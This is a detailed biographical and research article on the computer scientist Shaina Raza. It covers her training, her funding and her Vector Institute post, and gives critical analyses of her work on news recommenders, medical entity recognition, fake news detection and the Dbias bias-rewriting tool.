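# Shaina Raza: career and research, from news recommendation to the Vector Institute

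## Training, appointments and present role

Shaina Raza is a Toronto computer scientist who studies bias and misinformation in text and images, and ways of evaluating AI models. As of 1 December 2026, the staff page of the Vector Institute, an independent, non-profit AI research institute, listed her as Lead Scientist, Responsible AI. Vector and others use "responsible AI" to mean work on fairness, safety, transparency and the social and environmental harms of AI. Raza came to this field after a doctorate on software that chooses news articles for readers and a period of public health research during the COVID-19 pandemic.

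### Doctorate at Ryerson University

Raza earned her PhD in computer science at Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University) in Toronto, under Professor Chen (Cherie) Ding. Her dissertation, *News Recommender System Considering Temporal Dynamics and Accuracy-Diversity Tradeoff*, dates from 2021, though the university library didn't post it online until February 2024. It addresses how to recommend news that readers want without narrowing what they see. The university still described her as a PhD student on 21 May 2021 in *Out of the echo chamber* (Toronto Metropolitan University, 2021). She had graduated by September, according to *A more ethical approach to news recommender systems*, Naomi Chen's (2021) article for the student newspaper.

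Ryerson renamed itself Toronto Metropolitan University in 2022, so some biographies of Raza use the old name and others the new one. Both refer to the same degree from the same institution.

On Toronto Metropolitan University's *Research* page, Ding lists Raza among three doctoral students who graduated in 2021. Ding's projects on that page include detecting fake news and detecting bias in news articles, and Raza has also worked on both. The two have continued to publish together. The list of papers on Raza's personal website, *Shaina Raza, PhD*, includes joint work with Ding from 2019, 2022 and 2026.

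Raza told Chen that she met "a lot of discouragement" when she first proposed the topic, at a time when the large technology companies relied on tailoring content to each user. The paper came out two years later. One reason she gave for persisting was that, as an immigrant to Canada, she had seen people form opinions of minority groups from false information, and she thought more varied news might help. She said that if she had the time and the collaborators, she would like to study how news recommendation affects ethnic and religious groups in particular.

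Some of her early jobs were in the same field. *Shaina Raza*, her profile on The Org, a website that collects staff listings from many organisations, lists her as a research assistant at Ryerson and at two companies, MedCurrent and Summery, working on recommendation and retrieval systems. It also lists her as a machine learning engineer at AI HealthLink. It gives no dates for these jobs.

### Public health and editorial work

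Raza moved into public health through the Health System Impact Fellowship, which places doctoral trainees and postdoctoral researchers in health organisations instead of the usual university setting. The fellowship is run by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the federal agency that funds health research. CIHR's leaflet *Health System Impact Fellowship* describes an "Equitable AI" stream for postdoctoral fellows who, like Raza, have experience in computer science, data science or AI. They need an interest in public health but no training in it, and each works with one of Canada's public health agencies.

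Public Health Ontario, the provincial agency, hosted Raza's fellowship, and she had academic supervision at the University of Toronto, where The Org lists her at the Dalla Lana School of Public Health. In CIHR's *2021 Health System Impact Fellow Profiles*, she described her project as "AI-driven solutions to mitigate the social and psychological impact of COVID-19". By October 2022 she was working on long COVID, the illness that persists in some people after infection. That month she and three other fellows spoke at a webinar, which the Canadian Association for Health Services and Policy Research announced in its *Research to Impact Insights from CIHR Health System Impact Fellows* (2022).

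Public money paid for nearly all of her training. The table lists, in Canadian dollars, the scholarships, fellowships and research grants from her student and postdoctoral years and just after. Only the Health System Impact Fellowship has a second figure, which comes from the Government of Canada's register entry *Health System Impact Fellowships*.

| Award | Years | Amount | Source of the figure |
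|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipend, Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council | 2016–2020 | $11,000 a year | Raza |
| Ontario Graduate Scholarship, twice | 2019–2021 | $15,000 a year | Raza |
| Health System Impact Fellowship | 2021–2023 | $175,000 | Raza |
| The same fellowship, federal grant | September 2021 to August 2023 | $108,500 | Government of Canada |
| Postdoctoral fellowship, CIHR Institute of Population and Public Health | 2021–2023 | $85,000 a year | Raza |
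| AI4PH postdoctoral award | 2022–2023 | $20,000 a year | Raza |
| Post-COVID disparity analysis, as co-applicant | 2023–2024 | $100,000 | Raza |

The gap between $175,000 and $108,500 probably comes from shared funding. Raza wrote in her CIHR profile that CIHR and Public Health Ontario jointly funded the fellowship, and the federal register may show only the federal share. An undated University of Manitoba notice, *Health System Impact Fellowship*, lists postdoctoral awards under the scheme at $155,000 over two years.

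Two of the rows may also record the same award. Two years at $85,000 come to $170,000, close to the figure Raza gives for the Health System Impact Fellowship, and the years are identical. The Population Health Analytics Lab's *Shaina Raza*, a University of Toronto biography from her time there, mentions one fellowship, with money from CIHR's Institute of Population and Public Health and from Public Health Ontario. Adding the two rows together could therefore count the same money twice. The award in the next row came from AI4PH, a Canadian programme that trains public health researchers and practitioners in AI and the handling of large data sets.

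Alongside the fellowship, Raza took up editorial work at Elsevier, the scientific publisher. The Population Health Analytics Lab called her a managing editor for Elsevier's computer science journals. Raza describes the role as "Transfer Manager & Scientific Editor", from 2021 to the present. Publishers use "transfer" to mean moving a manuscript that does not suit one of their journals to another that might take it.

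She also lists herself as a review editor for *Frontiers in Big Data* since 2022 and *IEEE Transactions on AI* since 2023, and as an editorial member of Springer's *Discover Computing* since September 2025. She has reviewed applications for CIHR's doctoral awards and for the National Killam Program, another Canadian funder of research. Her website is the only source for these posts.

### The Vector Institute

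According to The Org, Raza joined Vector in January 2023; no other source gives a month. Her federal fellowship agreement ran until the end of August 2023, so either she left the fellowship early or the two overlapped for some months. The agreement's dates may just be the term CIHR originally approved.

The Vector Institute opened in Toronto in 2017. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, co-founded the institute and is its Chief Scientific Advisor. The Province of Ontario, the federal government (through the research organisation CIFAR) and sponsoring companies provide part of its resources, according to the institute's acknowledgement in one of Raza's software projects. The institute describes its mission as "Bridging cutting-edge AI research with real-world application" in its July 2026 slide deck, *Responsible Generative AI in Practice*.

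Raza is a researcher employed by the Vector Institute as a member of its professional staff. Vector's faculty members, such as the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, are university professors affiliated with the institute. Raza belongs to the AI Engineering group, led by Kathryn Hume, a former chief technology officer of Tangerine Bank. The December 2026 staff page lists 40 people in the group, including software developers, machine learning specialists, product managers and interns. The Vector Institute describes the group's job as turning new research into systems that Canadian industry, government and health organisations can use.

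Raza's work spans the two groups more than the job titles suggest. She publishes in journals and at conferences much as a professor would, and in May 2026 her website listed more than 55 publications and 2,889 citations. But much of what she makes is software for other people to run, and her collaborators at Vector are mostly engineers on the same team.

The Vector Institute used two titles for Raza during 2026. Its *Team* page for AIXPERT, a research project with European Union funding, listed her as an applied machine learning scientist in November 2025, and her individual page, Vector Institute's *Shaina Raza*, still did in early May 2026. By late May, the staff page listed her as Lead Scientist, Responsible AI. On 30 June, the Vector Institute (2026) used the earlier title again in its press release for UnBias-Plus, a tool that flags and rewrites biased language.

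Madison McLauchlan (2026), in *Vector Institute launches open-source AI bias detector*, called Raza an applied machine learning scientist on the day of the release, as did Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) on 8 July. Both were quoting the statement in Vector's release, so neither is independent evidence of her post.

The newer title is the one to use, since Vector's staff page still listed it in December. The change looks like a promotion rather than a new name for the same grade. Two of her colleagues in AI Engineering are still applied machine learning scientists, and only two others are lead scientists, David Emerson for structured data, privacy and security and Ethan Jackson for AI agents and evaluations. The change most likely took effect in May 2026 and the press office adopted it a few weeks late, although an individual page can also go a long time without an update.

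### Honours

Three honours recur in Raza's biographies, and they measure very different things.

The oldest is a nomination in 2021 for the Governor General's Gold Medal, which recognises the highest academic standing among a Canadian university's graduate students. Raza's website and the Population Health Analytics Lab both mention the nomination, but their accounts probably come from Raza herself. CAHSPR's biography adds that she completed the doctorate "with distinction".

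In June 2025 she won the Responsible AI Leader of the Year award from Women in AI, an international network with more than 18,000 members. The organisers' announcement, *Women Leading AI* (Clement, Raj and Sala, 2025), lists her among nine winners in that category for Canada, the United States and Mexico. Their earlier announcement, *Finalists Announced for Women in AI Awards North America 2025* (Clement, Raj and Sala, 2025), lists the 26 finalists from whom the nine were chosen. Across all twelve categories there were more than 250 nominations, 170 finalists and a jury of 55. About a third of the finalists in her category won, and the award is a jury's judgement of a person's standing in the field. Raza's website accurately calls her "Winner" but does not mention the other eight, so a reader may assume there was only one.

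Her website also lists her among the "Top 2% Scientists Worldwide" in the October 2025 update of a list that Stanford University researchers compile with Elsevier. The compilers use Elsevier's publication database to combine several citation counts into one score, with some allowance for co-authorship and author order, and rank scientists by that score. The score measures how often other researchers cite someone's papers, and no jury reads or judges the work. The compilers publish one ranking for whole careers and another for a single recent year, and Raza does not say which one includes her. Her website is the only source for this listing.

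### Terms used in the later sections

A **language model** is a neural network that has been trained on large amounts of text and can classify, label or write text. During training, the network predicts missing words or the next word in a passage, and a procedure slightly adjusts its internal numbers after each error. After enough text, these numbers hold a good deal of information about how words go together, which is useful for many tasks besides predicting words.

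**Fine-tuning** is further training of such a model on a smaller set of examples for one task. To build a detector of biased language, for example, a researcher might have people mark several thousand sentences as biased or neutral, then continue training the model on them. The result depends heavily on the people who did the marking, because if they disagreed about what counts as biased or shared a blind spot, the model learns that too.

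**Named entity recognition** means finding and labelling the items a text mentions. Given the sentence "She felt exhausted for three months after catching COVID-19", a medical system would label "exhausted" as a symptom and "COVID-19" as a disease. Researchers choose the categories, which can be diseases, places or biased phrases. Raza has used the method for both health text and news.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Its weakness is that the tasks can differ from what people care about. For example, a model can score well on a thousand questions about fairness and still treat someone unfairly in a situation the questions didn't cover.

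A **recommender system** picks items for a user from a collection too large to look through. A news recommender picks articles, usually based on what the reader has clicked before. Raza, Bashir and Naseem (2022), in *Accuracy meets Diversity in a News Recommender System*, describe a common two-step design. A retrieval model first selects a manageable set of related items from the collection, and a ranking model then orders that set according to users' clicks or ratings. Anything the retrieval step misses never reaches the ranking step. News sites also have a commercial reason to favour articles that resemble a reader's earlier choices, because clicks bring in revenue.

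## Doctoral research on accuracy and diversity in news recommendation

Raza's dissertation addresses two problems in news recommendation software. Readers' interests change quickly, so a system that relies on someone's whole reading history can miss what they want today. A system tuned only for accuracy also keeps offering articles like the ones a reader has already clicked, which narrows what they see. Accuracy here means how well the recommended articles match what the reader later clicks or rates highly, and diversity means the average difference between all pairs of articles in one reader's list.

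Her supervisor, Ding, co-wrote the main papers connected with the dissertation. The work includes simple linear models, which train quickly, and a neural network, D2NN, which can use more information about each article and reader.

### Why news is hard to recommend

Raza and Ding (2020) also surveyed the field in *News Recommender System*, which covers about 126 papers published since mid-2012, 92 of which proposed a recommender. They list several ways news differs from films or music. An article can go out of date within hours, while a film stays in the catalogue for years. Many readers are anonymous. A busy news site may receive more than 100 requests a second and should answer each within a tenth of a second.

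These conditions weaken collaborative filtering, a common method that recommends what similar users liked. By the time enough people have clicked on a story, it is often old, so most designers compared the content of articles with a reader's profile instead. Raza and Ding mainly criticize designers for putting too much emphasis on accuracy, and earlier surveys for mostly ignoring how recommendations affect readers. Someone who sees only similar stories may get bored and may eventually avoid opposing views.

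*A News Recommender System Considering Temporal Dynamics and Diversity* (Raza, 2021), a summary of the in-progress dissertation, separates readers' long-term interests from their short-term ones. A basketball fan may have a long-term interest in the Toronto Raptors and read about them for years. The same person may also follow a short-term interest, reading about a COVID-19 emergency, then recoveries, then the stock market after the pandemic. Each click in that sequence depends partly on the one before, and the sequence may end within a day.

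### The linear models

Raza dealt with changing interests and with diversity in two separate linear models.

The model for changing interests uses matrix factorisation. This method starts with a table of ratings that has a row for every reader and a column for every article. Nearly all the cells are empty. The method gives each reader and each article a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a reader's list by an article's list comes close to the ratings already in the table. The same multiplication then fills the empty cells with predicted ratings. Raza added adjustments for the time of the rating and for the article's category and subcategory. The year and month of a rating help the model detect lasting interests, and the hour and minute help it detect passing ones.

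Few news readers rate articles, so Raza estimated ratings from how positive or negative their comments were. Adding time and category made the model's predictions more accurate. For lists of 10 or 20 articles, the model also beat the neural networks she compared it with, but the networks did better on longer lists. She argued that short lists matter more because readers rarely have the patience to look further.

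For diversity, she used a generalised linear model and changed its penalties. A model with many adjustable weights can fit past ratings too closely, and the usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the Ridge version, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights (the l2 penalty) to the prediction error. Lasso adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values (the l1 penalty). With both, the model looks for the weights that minimise:

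Σ (r − r̂)² + λ₁ Σ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σ wⱼ²

Here r is a known rating, r̂ is the model's prediction of it, and the wⱼ are the weights. λ₁ sets the strength of the Lasso penalty and λ₂ sets the strength of the Ridge penalty. Setting either to zero removes its penalty.

Ridge shrinks all the weights but rarely removes any, so nearly every feature still affects the prediction. Lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. Raza argues that Ridge suits accuracy, while Lasso sacrifices some accuracy for diversity, so changing the strengths of the two penalties changes the balance between accuracy and diversity.

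The connection with diversity is indirect, since neither penalty measures how different the articles in a list are. A model with fewer active features probably fits a reader's history less closely, which would move articles outside the reader's usual topics up the list. Raza reports that this model had a better combined score than the systems she compared it with, including SLIM, an established linear recommender, but her summary gives no figures.

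### How D2NN works

Raza and Ding described D2NN in a March 2021 preprint, *Deep Dynamic Neural Network to trade-off between Accuracy and Diversity*. They published a conference paper with a similar title the same year, *Deep Neural Network to Tradeoff between Accuracy and Diversity*. The description and figures here are from the preprint.

D2NN turns articles and readers into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compares them in five steps:

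1. BERT, a language model, turns each word of the headline and of a short passage from the article into a vector. Raza and Ding trained it on news text, because versions trained on general text gave worse recommendations. Another layer then looks at three neighbouring words at a time, so that "second" and "wave" in a headline about COVID-19 can count as a phrase.
2. An attention mechanism, which is a set of learned weights, makes the more useful words count for more. The network then weights the headline, passage, category and subcategory in the same way and adds them up to get one vector for the article.
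3. For long-term interests, the network adds up the vectors of all the articles the reader has clicked.
4. For short-term interests, an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence in order and carries information forward, goes through the recent clicks. More attention weights then reduce the effect of repeated clicks. If someone has opened five stories about COVID-19 and one about house prices, the house-price story can still have some influence.
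5. The network combines the long-term and short-term vectors into one vector for the reader. It multiplies this by the vector of a candidate article, number by number, and adds up the results. A higher total means a more likely click.

During training, the network learns to distinguish each article the reader clicked from five they passed over. This objective rewards only correct predictions of clicks. Unlike the 2022 system described below, D2NN has no separate term for diversity, so any variety has to come from how it represents the reader.

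Raza and Ding tested this by removing parts of the network. Without the attention weights on recent clicks, diversity on the New York Times data fell from 0.572 to 0.467, and accuracy fell much further, from 0.479 to 0.219. With only the short-term part, diversity rose to 0.729 but accuracy fell to 0.292. With only the long-term part, both scores were lower than with the short-term part alone. The results support their view that variety comes mostly from recent reading and that good predictions need both parts.

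### Tests on past clicks

Raza and Ding used two datasets. The New York Times data covers 240,000 readers, 15,000 articles and 2 million clicks during 2017 and 2018, or roughly eight clicks per reader. MIND-small, a reduced version of a public Microsoft News dataset, covers 50,000 readers and about 157,000 clicks over six weeks in late 2019, or roughly three per reader. Raza and Ding count any interaction with an article, including a comment, as a click.

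They sorted each reader's clicks by time, kept the last one for testing and the one before it for tuning, and trained on the rest. Each system then produced lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 articles. They compared D2NN with nine other systems and ran every experiment ten times, but they report only one figure for each result, with no measure of variation between runs.

For accuracy they used a measure called NDCG, which gives more credit when a relevant article is near the top of the list. They averaged accuracy and diversity over the four list lengths and combined them in a tradeoff score:

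tradeoff = 2 × accuracy × diversity / (accuracy + diversity)

On the New York Times data, D2NN scored 0.479 for accuracy and 0.572 for diversity. Their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum, is 0.521. The next best system, DKN, which combines the text of the news with a database of known facts, scored 0.392 on the same measure.

The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The table compares it with an ordinary average of the same figures.

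| System, New York Times data | Accuracy | Diversity | Tradeoff score | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2NN | 0.479 | 0.572 | 0.521 | 0.525 |
| DKN | 0.331 | 0.482 | 0.392 | 0.406 |
| LSTUR-ini | 0.252 | 0.758 | 0.379 | 0.505 |
| GRU4Rec+ | 0.057 | 0.841 | 0.107 | 0.449 |

GRU4Rec+, which predicts the next click from the sequence of clicks in a session, produced the most diverse lists, but they contained very few articles that readers went on to click. Its tradeoff score is therefore only 0.107. An ordinary average would have put it ahead of DKN.

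The low score is fair, because diversity alone is easy to achieve. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on Danish news in which a list of randomly chosen articles had a wider mix of categories than any of the real recommenders' lists. However, the choice of formula does affect D2NN's lead. With an ordinary average, D2NN would still come first, but only 0.020 ahead of LSTUR-ini, a system that concentrates on recent interests.

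### Weaknesses in the results

D2NN's lead is much smaller on MIND-small, where it scored 0.403 against DKN's 0.397, and even that lead is uncertain. Putting Raza and Ding's published accuracy and diversity figures for D2NN into their own formula gives 0.395, slightly below DKN. The same calculation reproduces the published score for eight of the ten systems, all except D2NN and LSTUR-ini. One of the printed figures may be a misprint, but the published results don't establish a lead.

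The list lengths also matter.

| Articles in list, MIND-small | D2NN accuracy | DKN accuracy | D2NN diversity | DKN diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.335 | 0.447 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.488 | 0.512 |
| 20 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.481 | 0.409 |
| 50 | 0.427 | 0.379 | 0.485 | 0.428 |

DKN did better on both measures for lists of 5 and 10, and D2NN did better on both for lists of 20 and 50. By Raza's own argument about readers' patience, the shorter lists deserve at least as much weight. Raza and Ding suggest that D2NN does better on the New York Times data because the data covers a longer period, which seems plausible, since half of the network learns long-term interests.

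They also write that D2NN had the highest AUC, the chance that a system ranks a clicked article above one the reader passed over. This is true for the New York Times data but not for MIND-small, where BERT4Rec, a recommender adapted from BERT, scored slightly higher than D2NN (0.541 against 0.538).

A more serious concern is that some of the competing systems may not have worked properly. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and five of the nine systems scored below that on both datasets. GRU4Rec+ scored 0.215 on the New York Times data, so it usually ranked the clicked article below the others. Raza and Ding say they used the best settings for every system, but scores this far below chance suggest that some were badly suited to the task or set up incorrectly. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that D2NN works well. The comparison with DKN, which scored above 0.5 on both datasets,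 is more informative.

The combined measure also has more than one version. In her summary of the dissertation, Raza defines it as a weighted sum of the F1-score and the average of diversity and novelty. The F1-score combines the share of recommended articles that are relevant with the share of relevant articles that the system finds, and novelty is the share of recommended articles that the reader doesn't already know. A weighted sum doesn't penalise imbalance between the two parts as the harmonic mean does, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

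In the abstract of her dissertation, Raza reports a 10–30% improvement over other recommenders on "this new tradeoff metric". The published D2NN scores are 33% higher than DKN's on the New York Times data and 1.5% higher on MIND-small. Both figures fall outside that range, which must therefore come from other comparisons or another version of the metric.

### Filter bubbles and what readers want

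Raza publicly presented the research as a way out of filter bubbles, in which readers see only news that fits their existing views and interests. In May 2021, she told Toronto Metropolitan University that anti-vaccination misinformation was a clear example, and that news recommenders had an important role in helping readers escape. Speaking to Chen that September, she also cited political polarisation and the false information about minority groups that had prompted her research. She said that at one point early on "no one would listen to me", but that after publication she received invitations to talk about the work.

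In her strongest public claim, she told the university, "We have found that accuracy does not guarantee a better user experience." The article refers to a recently published paper without naming it, most likely Raza and Ding's 2020 conference paper on the Lasso-Ridge model, because both the article and Raza's summary of that model describe accuracy and diversity in a single optimisation framework.

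According to her summary, she measured prediction error, the relevance of the recommended articles, diversity and novelty in this work. The closest thing to readers' opinions is the sentiment of their comments, which is a poor guide to satisfaction because someone may write an angry comment about a story they were glad to have read.

Raza found a trade-off between accuracy and diversity with these measurements, but they can't show which mix readers prefer. The D2NN tests have the same limit because they replay past clicks and don't survey readers. In the D2NN paper, Raza and Ding call it their "general assumption" that accurate and diverse recommendations satisfy readers more, and they plan a user study to find out whether D2NN increases clicks. Her own results don't demonstrate her claim, though it may still be right. In an online experiment with 338 people, other researchers found that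 recommending more diverse news could increase satisfaction with almost no loss of accuracy.

The claim about filter bubbles has a similar gap. Ding told Chen that more diverse recommendations could include stories with other political viewpoints. D2NN uses headlines, passages and categories, but no labels for political viewpoint, and its diversity score measures only how different the articles are. A list with one story each on tennis, house prices and the weather could score well without containing any view the reader disagrees with.

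### The 2022 system and later research

After the doctorate, Raza returned to the problem with Syed Raza Bashir and Usman Naseem, and they presented their system at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in October 2022. The system has two "towers", one network for articles and one for users, and compares their outputs to predict whether a user will click on an article. In the usual version of this design, the two networks work separately until their outputs are compared. In this system, each network also receives a vector that carries information from the other.

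*Incorporating accuracy and diversity in a news recommender system*, by Raza, Bashir and colleagues, presents a two-tower network with a term for diversity in its training objective. News sites publish far more in some categories than in others, and the largest can crowd out the rest. The diversity term penalises the network when the vectors of articles in smaller categories follow a different statistical pattern from those in the largest one. What the network learns from the largest category can then help it recommend articles from the others.

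The COLING system had a tradeoff score of 68.9% on MIND, against 63.6% for BERT4Rec. The paper defines the score as an average over lists of 10, 20 and 50 articles, but the published figures match the 50-article lists alone. Averaging as the paper describes gives about 60.6% and 52.8%, a larger lead.

The diversity measure is harder to accept. Raza and her co-authors treated a high Gini index as good, but the index normally measures inequality, so a high value would mean that a few items or categories dominate. They may have reversed the scale, but they don't give a formula for the index.

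By 2025, researchers treated diversity as one of the main tests of a news recommender, though most still added it by reordering a finished list. Li and colleagues instead let editors set targets for the whole list, such as the share of articles that mention opposition parties or have a positive tone. This is closer to the variety of viewpoints that Raza and Ding described to journalists. Li and colleagues also tested their system on past clicks and left studies with readers for later.

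## Postdoctoral work on health text, fake news and biased reporting

After her doctorate, Raza mostly used language models to label text. Her main papers from 2022 describe systems that find medical details in case reports, classify news as real or fake, and replace biased words in news sentences. Each system fine-tunes BERT or a related model on labelled examples. General-purpose language models can now do this labelling from written instructions, so the scores below are mainly of historical interest.

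### BioEN and medical text

In December 2022, Raza, Deepak John Reji, Femi Shajan and Syed Raza Bashir published *Large-scale application of named entity recognition to biomedicine and epidemiology* in *PLOS Digital Health*. The paper introduced BioEN, a free Python package that finds medical and personal details in ordinary text.

BioEN recognises 42 kinds of entity, while most earlier systems recognised only a few, such as diseases, genes and chemicals. Some of the 42 are clinical, such as symptoms, medications, doses and laboratory values, and others describe the patient, such as age, sex, occupation and family history. Raza and her co-authors included the patient details because social and demographic factors also affect health, and they suggest that tracking them could help reduce health disparities.

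The package works in four steps:

1. A parser extracts plain text from a text file, table or PDF.
2. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, gives each word or word fragment a label, taking the surrounding words into account.
3. Another component joins neighbouring fragments into phrases. It drops anything without a label and any entity with a confidence score of 0.4 or less.
4. The user gets a table of entities or, for a PDF, a copy with the entities highlighted.

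The training data came from MACCROBAT, a set of 200 published case reports that researchers with experience of clinical language had annotated by hand. It has 3,652 sentences and 59,164 annotations. Of this data, 70% was used for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The package was also trained on some COVID-19 text so that it would recognise the new disease.

The F1-scores in this table are calculated for labelled entities instead of recommended articles. NCBI-Disease is a set of research abstracts with the diseases marked, and i2b2-2012 is a set of hospital discharge summaries.

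| System | MACCROBAT | NCBI-Disease | i2b2-2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioEN | 91.89 | 90.28 | 89.54 |
| BioBERT | 87.51 | 85.04 | 87.04 |
| BiLSTM-CNN-Char | 84.20 | 84.26 | 78.73 |
| BlueBERT | 82.74 | 82.37 | 80.99 |
| ClinicalBERT | 80.04 | 82.05 | 79.51 |
| SciBERT | 75.02 | 75.46 | 76.08 |

BioEN came first on all three, ahead of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical literature. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete training may have lowered the other systems' scores on MACCROBAT, so BioEN's real lead there may be smaller.

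As an example, they ran BioEN on part of a case report about a man in his 40s with COVID-19 and an air-filled cavity in his lung. It labelled "COVID-19" as a disease, "cough" and "dyspnoea" (breathlessness) as symptoms, "CT" as a diagnostic procedure and "10×18 cm" as an area, all with confidence above 0.99. They report that two biomedical experts validated the results, but some look wrong. BioEN labelled "40s" as medical history instead of age. It also labelled "general condition" as a diagnostic procedure with a confidence of 0.9999, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct label.

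The summary of 100 COVID-19 case reports has the same problem. Its list of common medications includes homocysteine, an amino acid that the body produces. It also reports endometriosis "only in male patients", which is either a labelling error or a slip in the text. Anyone using the package to count diseases or drugs would need to check the results by hand.

In *Clinical Application of Detecting COVID-19 Risks* (2022), Bashir (the first author), Raza, Veysel Kocaman and Urooj Qamar used a different network to find clinical details and social factors such as employment, smoking and diet. They also added a step that hides patients' personal information.

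### The fake news detector

Raza's work on fake news began before her fellowship. *Automatic Fake News Detection in Political Platforms* (Raza, 2021) described a detector that combines articles with social media reactions. *Fake news detection based on news content and social contexts* (Raza and Ding, 2022) presented a similar system in detail. Raza and Ding submitted the second paper to the *International Journal of Data Science and Analytics* in April 2021, while Raza was still a doctoral student, and the journal published it in January 2022.

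They aimed to detect fake news within minutes of its release. They write that previous early-detection systems usually needed at least 12 hours of data on how a story spread.

The detector uses an article's content and its social context. The content includes the headline, text, author, source, publication time and political leaning. The social context includes users' comments and votes, an overall "crowd response" and an estimate of each user's credibility.

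To estimate credibility, the system gives a user's posts and comments to a language model that was not trained on examples of credible users. The model classifies each user as new, very uncredible, uncredible, credible or very credible. It was trained on a general collection of sentence pairs, which Raza and Ding admit may be only partly relevant to judging credibility.

The main network adapts BART, a language model from Facebook. It joins the content and social context into one chronological sequence. An encoder reads the sequence in both directions to interpret each word in context. A decoder then reads it from left to right, using earlier text and reactions to predict what comes next. A final layer gives the probabilities that the article is real or fake.

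#### Data and labels

The articles came from NELA-GT-2019, which has 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources. The social context came from Fakeddit, a collection of more than a million Reddit posts. Raza and Ding used only data from 2019 so that the two datasets would cover the same period.

NELA-GT-2019 rates news sources but not individual articles, so each article took on its source's rating. Raza and Ding then combined this with three other signals. They labelled an article fake if any one of these was true:

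- its source was unreliable;
- Fakeddit put it in a category such as satire, misleading content or manipulated content;
- the credibility model rated the user "uncredible" or "very uncredible";
- the crowd response was "fake", which they based on users' scores for the story.

An article counted as real only if it passed all four tests. An accurate report from a reliable newspaper could therefore get a "fake" label because Reddit users disliked it.

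#### Results

The detector agreed with these labels 74.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for FANG, the best of the competing systems. Raza and Ding report that, in a test on 90,787 items, the detector wrongly flagged 12,997 of the real items (28%) and missed 9,793 of the fake ones (22%). These error rates were too high for a site to use it to remove stories automatically, but it might have helped people decide which ones to check first.

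Content and social context worked better together than separately:

| Information the detector used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Content and social context | 74.8% |
| Both, without user credibility | 68.0% |
| Both, without crowd response | 66.7% |
| Social context only | 65.9% |
| Content only | 61.8% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the labels were based partly on crowd response and user credibility. Removing crowd response from the detector's input would therefore lower its score even if the crowd's opinion had nothing to do with the truth.

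The early detection test used the same labels, so it has the same problem. The detector beat the other systems at every deadline from 15 minutes to two hours. Raza and Ding acknowledge that source ratings are a stand-in for judgements of individual articles, and that relying too much on such labels could make the model less useful elsewhere. They suggest labelling articles by hand, though they note that this is slow. They don't discuss the overlap between the detector's inputs and its labels.

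### Dbias and biased wording

Dbias is a free Python package that looks for biased language in news and suggests other wording. Raza, Reji and Ding (2022) describe it in full in *Dbias*. Raza also wrote a shorter workshop paper, *An Approach to Ensure Fairness in News Articles* (August 2022), with Reji, Dora D. Liu, Bashir and Usman Naseem.

The main paper follows the headline "Don't buy the pseudo-scientific hype about tornadoes and climate change" through the package:

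1. **Detection.** DistilBERT estimates the probability that the sentence is biased, and classifies this one as biased.
2. **Recognition.** A second model, based on RoBERTa, marks the biased words. This is named entity recognition with biased phrases as the entities. Here it marks "pseudo-scientific hype".
3. **Masking.** The package hides the marked words.
4. **Filling in.** BERT suggests words that fit the gap. If a sentence has several gaps, it fills them one at a time.
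5. **Checking.** The detector from the first step scores the new sentences. The package keeps those with a bias probability below 0.5, or below that of the previous version.

The result is "Don't buy the information about tornadoes and climate change". This removes the loaded phrase but changes the meaning from rejecting exaggerated claims to rejecting any information on the subject. It is also still an instruction about what to believe. Raza and colleagues write that their replacements don't affect the news content or the overall opinion, though they add that this may need more testing, and their own example suggests that it does.

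#### Test results

The detector had an F1-score of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for RoBERTa and 0.61 for a simple model based on word frequencies. Marking individual words was harder, and the recognition model scored 0.63. It missed about a third of the words labelled as biased in the data, and the later steps can't replace words it misses.

Raza and her co-authors measured fairness by disparate impact, the rate of positive results for a disadvantaged group divided by the rate for an advantaged one. They treated values between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. Dbias raised the ratio from 0.702 to 1.012, while the best of six other methods reached 0.923.

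However, a "positive result" in this test is a sentence labelled biased, so a ratio near 1 means that, for example, sentences about women and men get that label at similar rates. It doesn't show that the new sentences are neutral or accurate.

Another result suggests that much of the bias remained, at least as measured by the detector. The detector found 78.4% of the biased sentences before rewriting and 70.4% afterwards. The paper's explanation of the drop implies that the sentences kept their original labels. If so, the detector still classified about 70% of those sentences as biased after Dbias had rewritten them.

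#### Who decided what was biased

The training data came from *MBIC*, a dataset that Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) built from 1,700 sentences in left-wing, right-wing and centrist American news outlets. They recruited 784 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each sentence to ten of them. They labelled a sentence biased if more than half said it was, and a word biased if at least four highlighted it.

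Dbias was trained on the judgements of annotators who often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 149 sentences got no label because neither side had a majority. Liberals outnumbered conservatives and centrists, and annotators with similar politics agreed more often.

Raza and colleagues describe MBIC as having 17,000 sentences, ten times the figure Spinde and colleagues give. They may have counted each annotator's judgement as a separate sentence, since their version lists the annotator's age, gender and education. Alternatively, the figure may come from the "extended version" of MBIC that the workshop paper mentions. If they did count judgements, the same sentence could appear in both the training and test data, which would inflate the scores. Neither paper says whether copies of a sentence stayed together in the split.

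The authors also went through the records and added biased words themselves, partly from research on gendered wording in job advertisements. One of their examples of age bias is the word "recent" in "Apply if you are a recent graduate". They don't report whether anyone else checked these additions.

The main paper acknowledges that data labelled by crowd workers often contain social prejudices, which a model may learn. It proposes testing whether an annotator would make the same decision if the person concerned belonged to another demographic group, and it recommends that those who publish datasets be more open about how they label them. These are plans for later work, so they don't correct the labels in Dbias. They also don't cover the authors' own additions.

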